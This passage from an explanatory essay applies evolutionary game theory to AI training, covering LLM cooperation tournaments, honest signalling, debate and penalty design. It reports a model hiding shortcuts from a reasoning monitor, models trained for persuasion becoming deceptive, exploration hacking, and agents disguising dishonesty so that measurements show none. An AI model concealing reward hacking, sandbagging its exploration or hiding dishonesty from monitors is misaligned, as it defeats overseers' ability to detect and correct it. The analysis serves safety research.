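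Payne and Alloui-Cros call the unchanged population at 25% a stable equilibrium, but rounding may explain the lack of change. A type with two agents gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Under the replicator equation, smaller differences would accumulate. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

A language model's strategy can also vary between tournaments. Gemini cooperated in 93% of its moves in another tournament, where matches were long and most opponents were language models or the program that infers strategies.

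Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether changing the rules of a game makes selection favour cooperation. They paired six models in all combinations across four social dilemmas, with and without these mechanisms:

- repetition, in which the same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round
- mediation, in which players can let a mediator move for them, following a public rule that depends on who else has delegated
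- contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues then started from equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of the replicator equation. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff with equal shares | After selection |
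|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, and selection removed the little cooperation that came from GPT-4o. Selection raised cooperation almost to the maximum when any of the three mechanisms was in place. A fourth mechanism, reputation, let players see how new partners had behaved towards others. It raised the average payoff only to 0.32, or to 0.23 when players saw a fuller history, and its design did not allow a replicator calculation.

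These results depend on starting with equal shares. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Matches last five rounds on average. In a population of only tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat spreads once it exceeds one quarter of the population. If just two of the six models played like tit-for-tat and the rest always defected, equal shares would put the population above this threshold. If only one agent in a hundred started with tit-for-tat, the same equation would lead to defection.

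The replicator equation never adds a missing type, so these calculations show which existing types would become more common, but not whether training would produce a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner created the cooperative type themselves by writing its instruction. Its stability in the Prisoner's Dilemma means the other two types cannot invade it, but agents given a fourth instruction or built on a newer model might.

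### Who competes with whom

The outcome of selection can also depend on whether agents compete only with their own partners or with a wider population. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

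Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in groups that mixed two of five models. They calculated which model would prevail if agents tended to copy those with higher payoffs and new models rarely appeared. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. It usually contributed 2 per round for nine rounds and then nothing.

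To see why this succeeds, suppose that p is 0.9 and the other five players each contribute exactly 20. The pool ends at 118, just short of the target. Qwen has kept 22 units and the others 20 each, but the risk of disaster reduces their expected payoffs to 2.2 and 2.0. If Qwen had made its last contribution, all six would have kept 20 for certain. Skipping it cuts Qwen's expected payoff from 20 to 2.2, but Qwen still outscores its partners, so selection within the group favours it. At this risk level, populations shaped by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was chosen at random.

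In a population of 30, Qwen also competed with agents in groups that reached the target. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes its exact share, when p was 0.5 or 0.9. A population of seven or eight agents was enough for this switch. At low risk, Qwen prevailed in both populations. Removing a model from the list of candidates or weakening selection could also change the winner.

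*Population* size differs from *group* size, the number of agents that play together. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) varied group size in three social dilemmas. Selection acted on combinations of a model and an attitude, either selfish or collective. In groups of 64, selfish agents took over in all three games and payoffs collapsed. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved more cooperation in two of the games, but not in the third, a collective-risk game. A small group can consist mostly of cooperators by chance and then outperform other groups, which is much less likely with 64 members. Huynh and colleagues' population of six had no other groups to compete with, so selection between groups could not preserve cooperation there.

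Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

### Models that do not follow the payoffs

Evolutionary models of the disaster game predict that contributions depend on the risk, p. For players who care only about average payoffs, the best outcome for the group is to contribute nothing when p is below one half and just enough to reach the target when it is above. Human groups also responded to the risk in an earlier experiment that Huynh and colleagues cite, where half of the groups met the target when p was 0.9 and none did when it was 0.1.

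Huynh and colleagues found that four of their five models contributed roughly 20 units at every positive risk level. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where every unit contributed is lost. Several models correctly answered which option paid more at a given risk but still contributed nearly the same amount. Telling the agents that only their own cash mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Selection among such agents mostly acts on habits, so it may favour a model whose habit happens to suit the game.

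Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes how fast a population evolves under the replicator equation, but not the path it follows. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scaling does affect cooperation between language models, another departure from theory. Five models each played copies of themselves in 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and prompts in five languages.

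| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

In theory, larger payoffs can change how common each strategy is in a finite population, because they make selection stronger. Han and colleagues calculated that unconditional defection would become more common as payoffs grew. Averaged over the five language models, it became less common, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

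Rescaling a measured payoff table leaves the path predicted by a replicator calculation unchanged only if the agents keep playing the same way. If a developer counts points in hundreds instead of ones, the models may play differently, in which case the old table no longer applies.

A type's label can also fail to match its behavior. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. Researchers who define types by instruction, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did, should therefore check how each type behaves under the payoffs in use.

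### Starting mixtures and model families

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) varied both the model and the starting mixture, using a protocol that Willis and colleagues had introduced for earlier models. Each of four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned them into code. For each match of 1,000 rounds, each agent drew one of its type's 25 strategies at random. Zúñiga Bolívar used the average payoffs from these matches to simulate selection among 12 agents until one type took over, running 500 simulations per condition.

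The table shows how often the aggressive type took over. Some simulations began with four agents of each type, and others began with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The "prose" prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

| Model and prompt | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
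|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 2% | 12% | 24% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, standard | 2% | 22% | 14% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 14% | 36% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | 2% | 24% | 20% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 65% | 40% | 77% |
| Chance alone | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

Without noise, the aggressive type took over less often than chance would predict for all 12 combinations of model and prompt, even when it started as two thirds of the population. With noise and the same starting majority, it took over in 52% to 77% of simulations, much closer to the 67% expected by chance. The outcome therefore depended less on selection and more on the starting mixture.

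The payoffs help explain why cooperation spread so easily without noise. In all 12 combinations, cooperative agents earned more from one another than an aggressive agent earned from them. In nine, a cooperative agent earned more against aggressive agents than they earned from one another, so cooperative agents needed no minimum share of the population to spread among them. With Claude's standard strategies, for example, a lone cooperative agent among aggressive ones would earn 1.89 points per round, while the aggressive agents would earn 1.00 from one another. Claude's "aggressive" strategies cooperated about 30% of the time with cooperative partners, so they were far from unconditional defectors.

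Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt was an exception. Its cooperative agents earned 0.99 against aggressive agents, while aggressive agents earned 1.29 against each other. Without the neutral type, cooperative agents would need to exceed about 28% of the population to spread, but they make up only 17% of the aggressive-majority start.

Long matches also make cooperation easier to reach. With 1,000 rounds and these payoffs, tit-for-tat outscores unconditional defection once about one agent in 2,000 plays it. The results are therefore weak evidence about short encounters, where Payne and Alloui-Cros saw cooperation disappear.

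Zúñiga Bolívar found that the provider was the strongest correlate of the outcome, but this doesn't show that a provider's safety training caused it. Each model converted its own strategies into code, so differences in coding ability may have contributed. The two Google models also differed considerably from each other. Rankings of model families don't seem to last either. Populations of OpenAI's GPT-4o had the worst results in the donor game, while GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of these four models, although the games were different.

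A dominant model family can also limit which strategies arise later. If one model takes over and rewrites the prompts, every new strategy comes from that model. The kinds of prompts it tends to write then determine whether a population of defectors ever gets enough reciprocators to cross the threshold.

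## Whether selection reaches honesty

A message is worth sending only if somebody responds to it, and worth responding to only if it is usually true. Selection therefore has to change speakers and listeners together to reach honest communication, and a change in either helps only once the other has partly changed.

### Three ways a signalling game can end

A signalling game, in which a receiver must act on a sender's signal alone, can have three kinds of equilibrium:

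- honest, in which the signal reveals what the sender knows and the receiver acts on it
- uninformative, or "pooling", in which the sender behaves the same way whatever it knows and the receiver ignores it
- partly honest, or "hybrid", in which some senders signal truthfully, others send the same signal regardless, and receivers respond only some of the time

The Sir Philip Sidney game can have all three, depending on its payoffs. In the earlier example, a needy child gained 0.9 from the parent's resource, a healthy child gained 0.5, the parent lost 0.4 by giving it up, and relatedness was one half. Honesty was an equilibrium if the child lost between 0.3 and 0.7 by signalling.

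If signalling lowers a child's payoff by only 0.1, healthy children gain from begging too, and full honesty breaks down. Huttegger and Zollman show that partial honesty can replace it. Suppose half of all children are needy. At the hybrid equilibrium, every needy child signals, a third of the healthy ones do too, and parents give to a third of the children that signal. Three quarters of the signals are true, which makes giving and keeping equally good for the parent. A healthy child does equally well whether or not it signals, because signalling takes 0.1 from its payoff but brings a one-in-three chance of a net gain of 0.3 (its own 0.5, minus half of the parent's loss).

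The hybrid equilibrium is not an ESS, so a search for ESSs misses it. Yet in Huttegger and Zollman's 2010 simulations, it attracted considerably more starting populations than honest signalling did in comparable games, as did the uninformative equilibria.

Those simulations used a few chosen sets of payoffs. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, drew 1,000 sets at random and started 1,000 random populations in each game. In almost half of the games that had an honest equilibrium, hardly any populations reached it. Kane and Zollman then gave children two signals, one that lowered the child's payoff enough to support full honesty and one that lowered it too little. In the vast majority of these games, populations were more likely to reach partial honesty with the second signal than full honesty with the first.

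A short calculation helps explain why expensive signals struggle. Suppose some parents give when they see a signal and the rest never give. A needy child gains by signalling only if the share of responsive parents exceeds

(cost of the signal) / (needy child's gain − relatedness × parent's loss)

With the payoffs above, the denominator is 0.7. A signal that lowers the signaller's payoff by 0.3 needs 43% of parents to respond before it gives a net benefit. This threshold rises to 86% for a reduction of 0.6 and falls to 14% for a reduction of 0.1.

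Very low signal costs create a different problem. If the cost is 0.01, parents at the hybrid equilibrium give to only one signaller in 30, which is close to never giving. Kane and Zollman found that populations seldom reached partial honesty when the cost was near zero.

### Starting from silence

A random starting population already contains plenty of signallers and responsive parents. In *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack instead started with populations in which 97% of senders never signalled and 97% of receivers never gave. For each equilibrium in the table, they drew a million sets of payoffs under which it exists and counted how often the population reached it within 1,000 generations.

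| Equilibrium | Reached from near-silence |
|---|---|
| Nobody signals, nobody gives | 99.96% |
| Nobody signals, receivers give anyway | 9.69% |
| Senders signal only when healthy, receivers give when there is no signal | 6.28% |
| Partly honest | 1.29% |
| Honest: senders signal only when needy | 0.27% |

Each row uses different payoffs, so the percentages do not add up to 100. They also depend on how Harrington and colleagues sampled the payoffs, and the time limit may have excluded slow cases. Kane and Zollman allowed 50,000 generations for partial honesty because populations approach it slowly.

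The third row also describes truthful communication, but there silence indicates need. Populations reach it more easily because they can pass through a stage where nobody signals and receivers give anyway. Healthy senders then begin to signal that they don't need the resource.

Partial honesty is a mixture of strategies, and copying by rank eliminates such mixtures, as the Hawk–Dove simulations showed. Harrington and colleagues found the same effect when they used tournament selection in populations of 100 and 1,000, which did not cycle around partial honesty as their infinite-population model did. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) simulated individual agents with random events. Their populations did move to partial honesty, but then swung irregularly and often widely around it. A developer who measured honesty only once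 in such a population could get a high or low figure depending on the timing.

*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) had pairs of reinforcement learners play the Sidney game with a sender that was either always in need or never in need. Under most payoffs, the sender learned to stay silent and the receiver learned to give regardless. A signal carries no information when the sender's state is fixed, so these results are weak evidence that individual learners can do without signals when need varies.

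### Poor codes between allies

Senders and receivers with identical interests can still end up with a bad code. In 1999 simulations by Martin Nowak and David Krakauer, populations settled on languages that used one signal for two objects and left other signals unused. Pawlowitsch set out to explain this in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (2006). *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) gives a complete description of the codes in which selection can get stuck.

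The following code for three equally likely events is one of them.

| Event | Signals that senders use | How receivers interpret those signals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 or 2 | A |
| B | 3 | sometimes B, sometimes C |
| C | 3 | sometimes B, sometimes C |

Communication succeeds two thirds of the time. It would succeed more often if senders reserved signal 2 for event B and receivers interpreted it that way. But a sender that makes this change alone always fails to communicate B, because receivers take signal 2 to mean A. A receiver that alone takes signal 2 to mean B misunderstands every sender that uses it for A. The population can leave this state if senders happen to stop using signal 2 for A, because receivers can then reinterpret it without any loss.

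Larger codes can be much worse. With n events, senders may use n − 1 signals for one event and a single signal for all the others. Hofbauer and Huttegger point out in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (2008) that average success is then only 2/n, or 20% for ten events.

Mutation can dislodge a population from a poor code, but whether it does depends on who mutates. Hofbauer and Huttegger studied games with two events, where the more common one has probability p and the poor outcome is that receivers always assume it. (If one event matters more than the other, p also reflects its importance.) When mutations are rare, this outcome can persist only if

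(receivers' mutation rate) / (senders' mutation rate) < (2p − 1)²

For p = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.64. If senders and receivers mutate equally often, the ratio is 1, and almost every population reaches perfect communication. If receivers mutate half as often as senders, some populations get stuck. Receiver mutation keeps producing agents that pay attention to signals, which gives informative senders an advantage. Sender mutation makes signals less reliable, which favours receivers that ignore them.

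In training, how much listeners explore may therefore matter as much as how much speakers explore. But Hofbauer and Huttegger proved their result only for two events and left larger codes for later work.

### Robots that evolved to signal

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, let signals evolve without a predefined list of strategies. Groups of ten robots foraged in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points near food and lost them near poison. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that others could see from a distance, but the program gave the light no meaning.

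A simple neural network turned the robot's sensor readings into wheel movements and light. The robot's genome, a string of bits, encoded the network's connection strengths. The program copied, recombined and mutated the genomes of the best performers over 500 generations. Most of this took place in simulation, and Floreano and colleagues then transferred evolved networks to real robots.

The robots in a group were either clones or unrelated, and selection acted either on each robot's score or on the whole group's score.

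| | Selection on individual scores | Selection on group scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | useful signals | useful signals |
| Unrelated robots | misleading signals | useful signals |

Unrelated robots that were selected individually evolved to light up away from the food, which drew competitors to the wrong place. Groups of these robots did worse than groups that could not use their lights. Clones gained nothing by misleading one another, even when they were scored individually, because helping a clone spreads the helper's own genome. This fits Hamilton's rule, which describes when selection favors helping relatives.

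Among the groups with useful signals, some signalled food and others signalled poison, which worked less well. Once a group had established one code, it rarely switched to the other. A robot that starts to signal food among robots that avoid blue light drives them away from the food, so the poison code persists for much the same reason as Pawlowitsch's ambiguous languages.

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots first learned to find food while flashing their lights at random. Successful robots gathered at the food and lit up the area around it, so others learned to approach the light. This crowded the food source, and selection began to favour robots that stayed dark near it.

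The robots never completely stopped giving information away. As fewer of them lit up near food, the light became a worse guide to it, other robots relied on the light less, and a robot lost less by lighting up. Selection against signalling weakened until mutation balanced it. In the end, the light carried little information and the robots' behaviour varied widely, with some approaching blue light and others avoiding it.

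In 2011 the same three researchers compared robot populations with different degrees of relatedness and found that signals became more reliable as relatedness rose. How often robots signalled was a poor predictor of how reliable their signals were. A developer who counts how often agents share information may therefore learn little about whether that information is true.

Copies of one language model resemble the clones, because a change in training alters all of them. Agents from rival developers are more like the unrelated robots. If each developer selects agents based only on how well its own agents do, the robot experiments give reason to expect misleading signals.

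### Models trained to win an audience

In one of the open-source games described earlier, deceptive programs formed a stable population, but the instructions had allowed deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when nobody asks for deception. They trained two small language models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each text had to be based on a source such as a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, who compared competing texts, explained their reasoning and chose one.

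El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model generates several texts and trains on those the audience prefers. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the audience's reasoning. Afterwards, a separate model checked the texts for false or harmful content. The table gives the main results.

| Task | Competitive gain | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
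| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These are relative increases, so the largest one does not mean that most posts were false. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

Rejection fine-tuning is a form of truncation selection applied to texts. The audience judged the texts without seeing the source, so an invented detail that made a product more attractive counted in the text's favour. Selecting for persuasiveness was enough to favour false texts, because they were somewhat more persuasive on average, just as short answers in the simulated token market were less accurate.

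El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. Training on randomly chosen texts would help separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning itself, which was the purpose of the neutral condition in the market experiment. The audience also never learned. In a signalling game, receivers stop responding to a signal if they keep losing by believing it, which limits what senders can gain by lying. Real customers may become warier too, although some false claims are hard to discover even after the purchase.

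### Selection acts on measured honesty

Developers can penalise dishonesty during training, but they can base the penalty only on what they measure. An agent can therefore avoid it either by behaving better or by hiding its behaviour.

Google reported an accidental test of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning it wrote out before answering. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

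Here is a hypothetical example of how selection can produce this. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 point and the penalty for being caught is 2 points. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model admits in its reasoning and 10% of those it doesn't mention.

| Behaviour | Average score without penalty | Average score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Admitted shortcut | 1 | −0.8 |
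| Unmentioned shortcut | 1 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, selection favors neither admitting a shortcut nor keeping quiet about it, but adding the penalty makes silence the highest-scoring strategy. Honest work would outscore silence only if the penalty exceeded 10 points, and a penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the monitor made a mistake.

Concealment may also be easier to reach than honest work. A model that already takes shortcuts can hide them by leaving out a sentence, but to stop taking them it has to solve the task properly. Small changes are therefore likely to produce concealment first, even when the penalty is large enough to make honest work the better strategy.

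Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy removes the direct pressure to conceal without creating any pressure to be candid, so the reasoning stays informative only as long as nothing else in training changes it.

### Debate

If human judges cannot check an answer themselves, another AI system might help them by pointing out its flaws. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who picks the winner. A debater that defends a false answer has to support it with further claims, at least one of which is false. Its opponent can challenge that claim and demand support for it, and so on until the dispute comes down to a point the judge can check.

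Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle a much larger class of problems than the judge could by checking one adviser's argument. The proof assumes ideal debaters, so it establishes what happens at the equilibrium but not whether training reaches it.

Debate has an advantage over the games above because it is zero-sum, which removes the invasion threshold when there are only two strategies. Let h be the probability that the judge picks an honest debater over a dishonest one. Debaters of the same type beat each other half the time. A lone honest debater among dishonest ones wins with probability h, while the others win about half their debates. A lone dishonest debater among honest ones wins with probability 1 − h. If h is above one half, honesty is therefore an ESS and also spreads from a single agent, whereas tit-for-tat needs other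 tit-for-tat players to spread.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) suggests that h can exceed one half. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story chose between them. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, selection for persuasion made models less truthful, but no opponent in that experiment had both the source and a reason to expose false claims.

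What it would take to rely on this in practice is the subject of *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It rests on four claims:

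1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim is that training comes close to an equilibrium, which requires the agent to have tried the strategies that would beat its current one. Suppose an agent tries an honest strategy once in a million debates on average and trains on 100,000. The chance that it tries the strategy even once is about 10%, and training can't reinforce a strategy the agent never tries.

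More training can overcome ordinary bad luck, but a capable model might also avoid such strategies on purpose. In what researchers call exploration hacking, a model that recognises it is in training and prefers to keep its present behaviour avoids trying the moves that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues' argument depends on exploration guarantees that would rule this out, and they treat obtaining those guarantees as an open research problem.

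A lack of skill can also keep selection from reaching honesty. Suppose an honest debater always wins when it finds the flaw in its opponent's case and wins 30% of the time when it doesn't. To win more than half its debates, it must find the flaw in more than two out of every seven. Below that rate, selection favours lying, even if skilled honesty is an ESS. Debate might still build the skill, because a liar also benefits from exposing other liars.

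One objection to the second claim is that a dishonest debater can break its case into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step in any reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires the answer to be stable, meaning that tiny errors in the estimated probabilities of the individual steps don't change it. Many real research questions may not meet that condition.

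The claim also depends on the judges. If people consistently prefer a false answer, the debater that gives it wins, h falls below one half on that question, and better training makes the agent give that answer more reliably.

To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to continue debate training during deployment, so that an agent whose honesty declines starts to lose debates and training corrects it. This correction comes only after some errors have occurred. An agent that produces one false result in a thousand may be acceptable when each result matters little and somebody can repeat the work. The argument therefore needs its fourth claim, and it doesn't extend to uses in which a single false result could cause a disaster.

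## What a designer can change: starting point, payoffs and matching

Unlike natural selection, a developer can choose the starting population, change the payoffs and arrange who meets whom. The dishonesty game with k = 3 is a hard test of these measures, because full honesty is an ESS but small steps never reach it. An agent with dishonesty u among agents with dishonesty v earns 3uv − u² − 4v, so the selection gradient is v.

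### Starting at the safe strategy

Pretraining and fine-tuning can give every agent an honest policy before selection begins, so honesty starts above its invasion threshold and rare dishonest mutants die out.

This doesn't protect against a change in all agents at once, which a single update can cause when agents share weights. If everyone's dishonesty shifts to 0.01, selection favours still more dishonesty, and the population reaches the maximum of 1 in the same twelve steps as before. Starting at an ESS is therefore enough only if the ESS is also convergence stable or the developer corrects such shifts.

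The developer has to notice a shift in time to correct it. Suppose evaluations detect dishonesty only above 0.05. Each step multiplies dishonesty by 1.5, so the population passes 0.05 at the fourth step. That leaves the developer eight steps to restore a saved honest version.

Restoring only some of the agents to full honesty may not work. If a share x of the population is fully honest and the rest have dishonesty d, the dishonest agents outscore the honest ones by d²(2 − 3x), so honest agents score higher only if they make up more than two thirds of the population. Even then, if average dishonesty is m, any agent with dishonesty between 0 and 3m outscores a fully honest one, so new mutants can restart the drift before selection has removed the old dishonest agents.

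A good start can disappear quickly. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained were fairly cooperative at first but became greedy in ordinary self-play. Tewolde and colleagues add that prompting or fine-tuning for cooperation depends on users and providers choosing to do it. A developer can start its own agents at a safe strategy but can't control where other developers start theirs.

### Changing the payoffs

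A developer can subtract a penalty for dishonesty from each agent's score. The size of the penalty matters less than how it varies with u and v:

| Penalty | Selection gradient | Small steps lead to full honesty from |
|---|---|---|
| none | v | no dishonest population |
| 0.2u | v − 0.2 | any level below 0.2 |
| 0.2u² | 0.6v | no dishonest population |
| 0.9uv | 0.1v | no dishonest population |
| 1.1uv | −0.1v | any level |

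The flat penalty of 0.2 per unit of dishonesty works near honesty because the gain from slightly more dishonesty shrinks to zero there, while the penalty per unit stays the same. If the whole population shifts to a dishonesty of 0.01, the gradient is −0.19, so the population returns to honesty. The quadratic penalty is also 0.2 for a fully dishonest agent, but it is almost zero for small lies, which is where the drift begins.

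With a flat rate of p, every population that starts below p moves to full honesty, so a rate of 1 or more covers the whole range. A lone honest agent can invade only from a lower starting point. With a rate of 0.2, for example, residents must be below 0.1. If residents are at 0.15, the lone agent would fail, although small steps would still take the population to honesty.

A penalty proportional to uv punishes the same lie more when others lie more, as might happen if a developer audited more often when reports in general got worse. Its coefficient is subtracted from k. A coefficient above 1 brings k below 2 and makes honesty convergence stable, and a coefficient above 2 brings k below 1, where a single fully honest agent can invade. A coefficient just below 1 only slows the growth of dishonesty. With a coefficient of 0.9, moving by half the gradient multiplies dishonesty by 1.05 per step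 instead of 1.5, so a population at 0.01 takes 95 steps to reach the maximum.

### Dishonesty that the penalty misses

If a monitor catches a tenth of dishonest acts, whatever their kind or size, a developer can make up for the missed ones by making the penalty ten times as large. But some dishonest acts are usually harder to catch than others.

Suppose the monitor can't detect dishonesty below 0.05, so the penalty is 0.2 for each unit above that level. Between 0.05 and 0.2, selection still favours more honest agents. Below 0.05 there is no penalty and the gradient is v again, so the population settles at 0.05, the highest level without a penalty. A better monitor would lower this level, but a higher penalty would not change it. Full honesty is still an ESS, but the population again can't reach it.

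Suppose instead that agents can disguise dishonesty completely, but doing so lowers their payoff by an extra 0.05 per unit. They will disguise it whenever the penalty is higher than that, so the effective penalty is 0.05 however large the official one is. A population that starts at 0.1 then becomes fully dishonest, while the developer's measurements show dishonesty falling to zero. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reports a similar effect, in which an accidental penalty made openly discussed shortcuts rarer and unmentioned ones more common.

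### Matching agents with their own kind

Biologists have long known another way to favour cooperation, which is to raise the chance that its benefits go to other cooperators. *Hamilton's rule*, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that selection favours a costly helpful act if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, describe the usual explanation of why some worker insects give up reproducing: a gene for helping can spread if the siblings who benefit are likely to carry copies of it. Van Cleve explains that Hamilton's measure of success, inclusive fitness, is equivalent to the invasion fitness of a mutant gene, so the rule is compatible with ESS analysis.

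For trained agents, r can be the probability that the program pairs an agent with a copy of itself. The rule then matches the condition Lichocki and colleagues found for copying in proportion to score.

In the dishonesty game, the same rule applies to small changes. For each unit by which an agent at level v becomes more honest, it gives up v and its partner gains 4 − 3v. Selection therefore favours honesty if

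r(4 − 3v) > v, or equivalently v < 4r/(1 + 3r)

With r = 0.1, every population that starts with dishonesty below about 0.31 converges to full honesty. Adding the flat penalty of 0.2 raises this limit to about 0.46.

Matching also makes the population's path depend on how much dishonesty harms others, which it did not under random pairing. With r = 0.1, dishonest agents meet dishonesty more often than honest agents do, so they suffer more of the harm. Raising the harm coefficient from 4 to 40 is then enough to move the population toward honesty from any starting level.

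Matching works only if the training process responds to it. Even if every partner is a copy of the agent, a gradient step that treats the partner as fixed ignores that the copy would change too. This may be why assortative matching alone produced no cooperation in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Matching must also continue as long as training does. If agents trained with r = 0.1 go on learning among strangers, full honesty becomes unreachable again.

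The insect research also suggests that the outcome can depend on which mutations are available. In an earlier model, sterile workers sometimes evolved more easily when queens mated twice, although this makes the workers less closely related. That model allowed only mutations that sterilise every worker in which they take effect. A rare recessive mutation of this kind sterilises half of the workers in an affected colony if the queen mated once and a quarter if she mated twice. If colonies do best with a quarter of their workers sterile, those whose queens mated twice have the advantage.

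Davies and Gardner also allowed mutations with partial effects. In one set of 100,000 randomly generated cases of altruistic sterility, a mutation could invade under single mating but not double mating in 10,304 cases, and the reverse was true in none. A developer who raises r might likewise see no benefit if every available change to an agent is too large.

### A signal that lets cooperators find each other

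Agents can sometimes arrange their own matching. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) describes one way, called a secret handshake, for games that have several ESSs with different payoffs. A mutant carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff and checks whether its partner carries it too. It plays the population's usual strategy with non-carriers and the strategy of a higher-payoff ESS with carriers.

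Full dishonesty is also an ESS of the dishonesty game with k = 3, and agents who play it against each other earn −2 each. Suppose a few agents carry a new signal, and are fully honest towards one another but fully dishonest towards agents without the signal. They earn 0 from one another and −2 from everyone else, as the residents do. Even two such agents have an advantage over the residents, so the signal removes the invasion threshold. It also removes the threshold for tit-for-tat agents that defect against anyone without the signal.

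The weakness is that other agents can display the signal without behaving as it promises. How much damage these imitators do depends on the game:

- In the one-shot donation game, an imitator that defects earns 3 from each honest carrier, while carriers earn 2 from one another. Imitators take over, so cooperation is only temporary, as Robson found for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.
- In the ten-round game, an imitator earns 3 from a tit-for-tat carrier, while two such carriers earn 20 each. Cooperation survives as long as tit-for-tat agents make up more than 1/18 of carriers.
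- In the dishonesty game, a fully dishonest imitator earns −1 from an honest carrier, so it loses if more than two thirds of carriers are honest. But a shared shift to 0.01 among the carriers starts the old drift within their group.

Robson concluded that the signal seems to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This outcome depends on finding a signal that few defectors already carry. If the signal has become common among defectors by chance, the threshold of 1/18 applies from the start.

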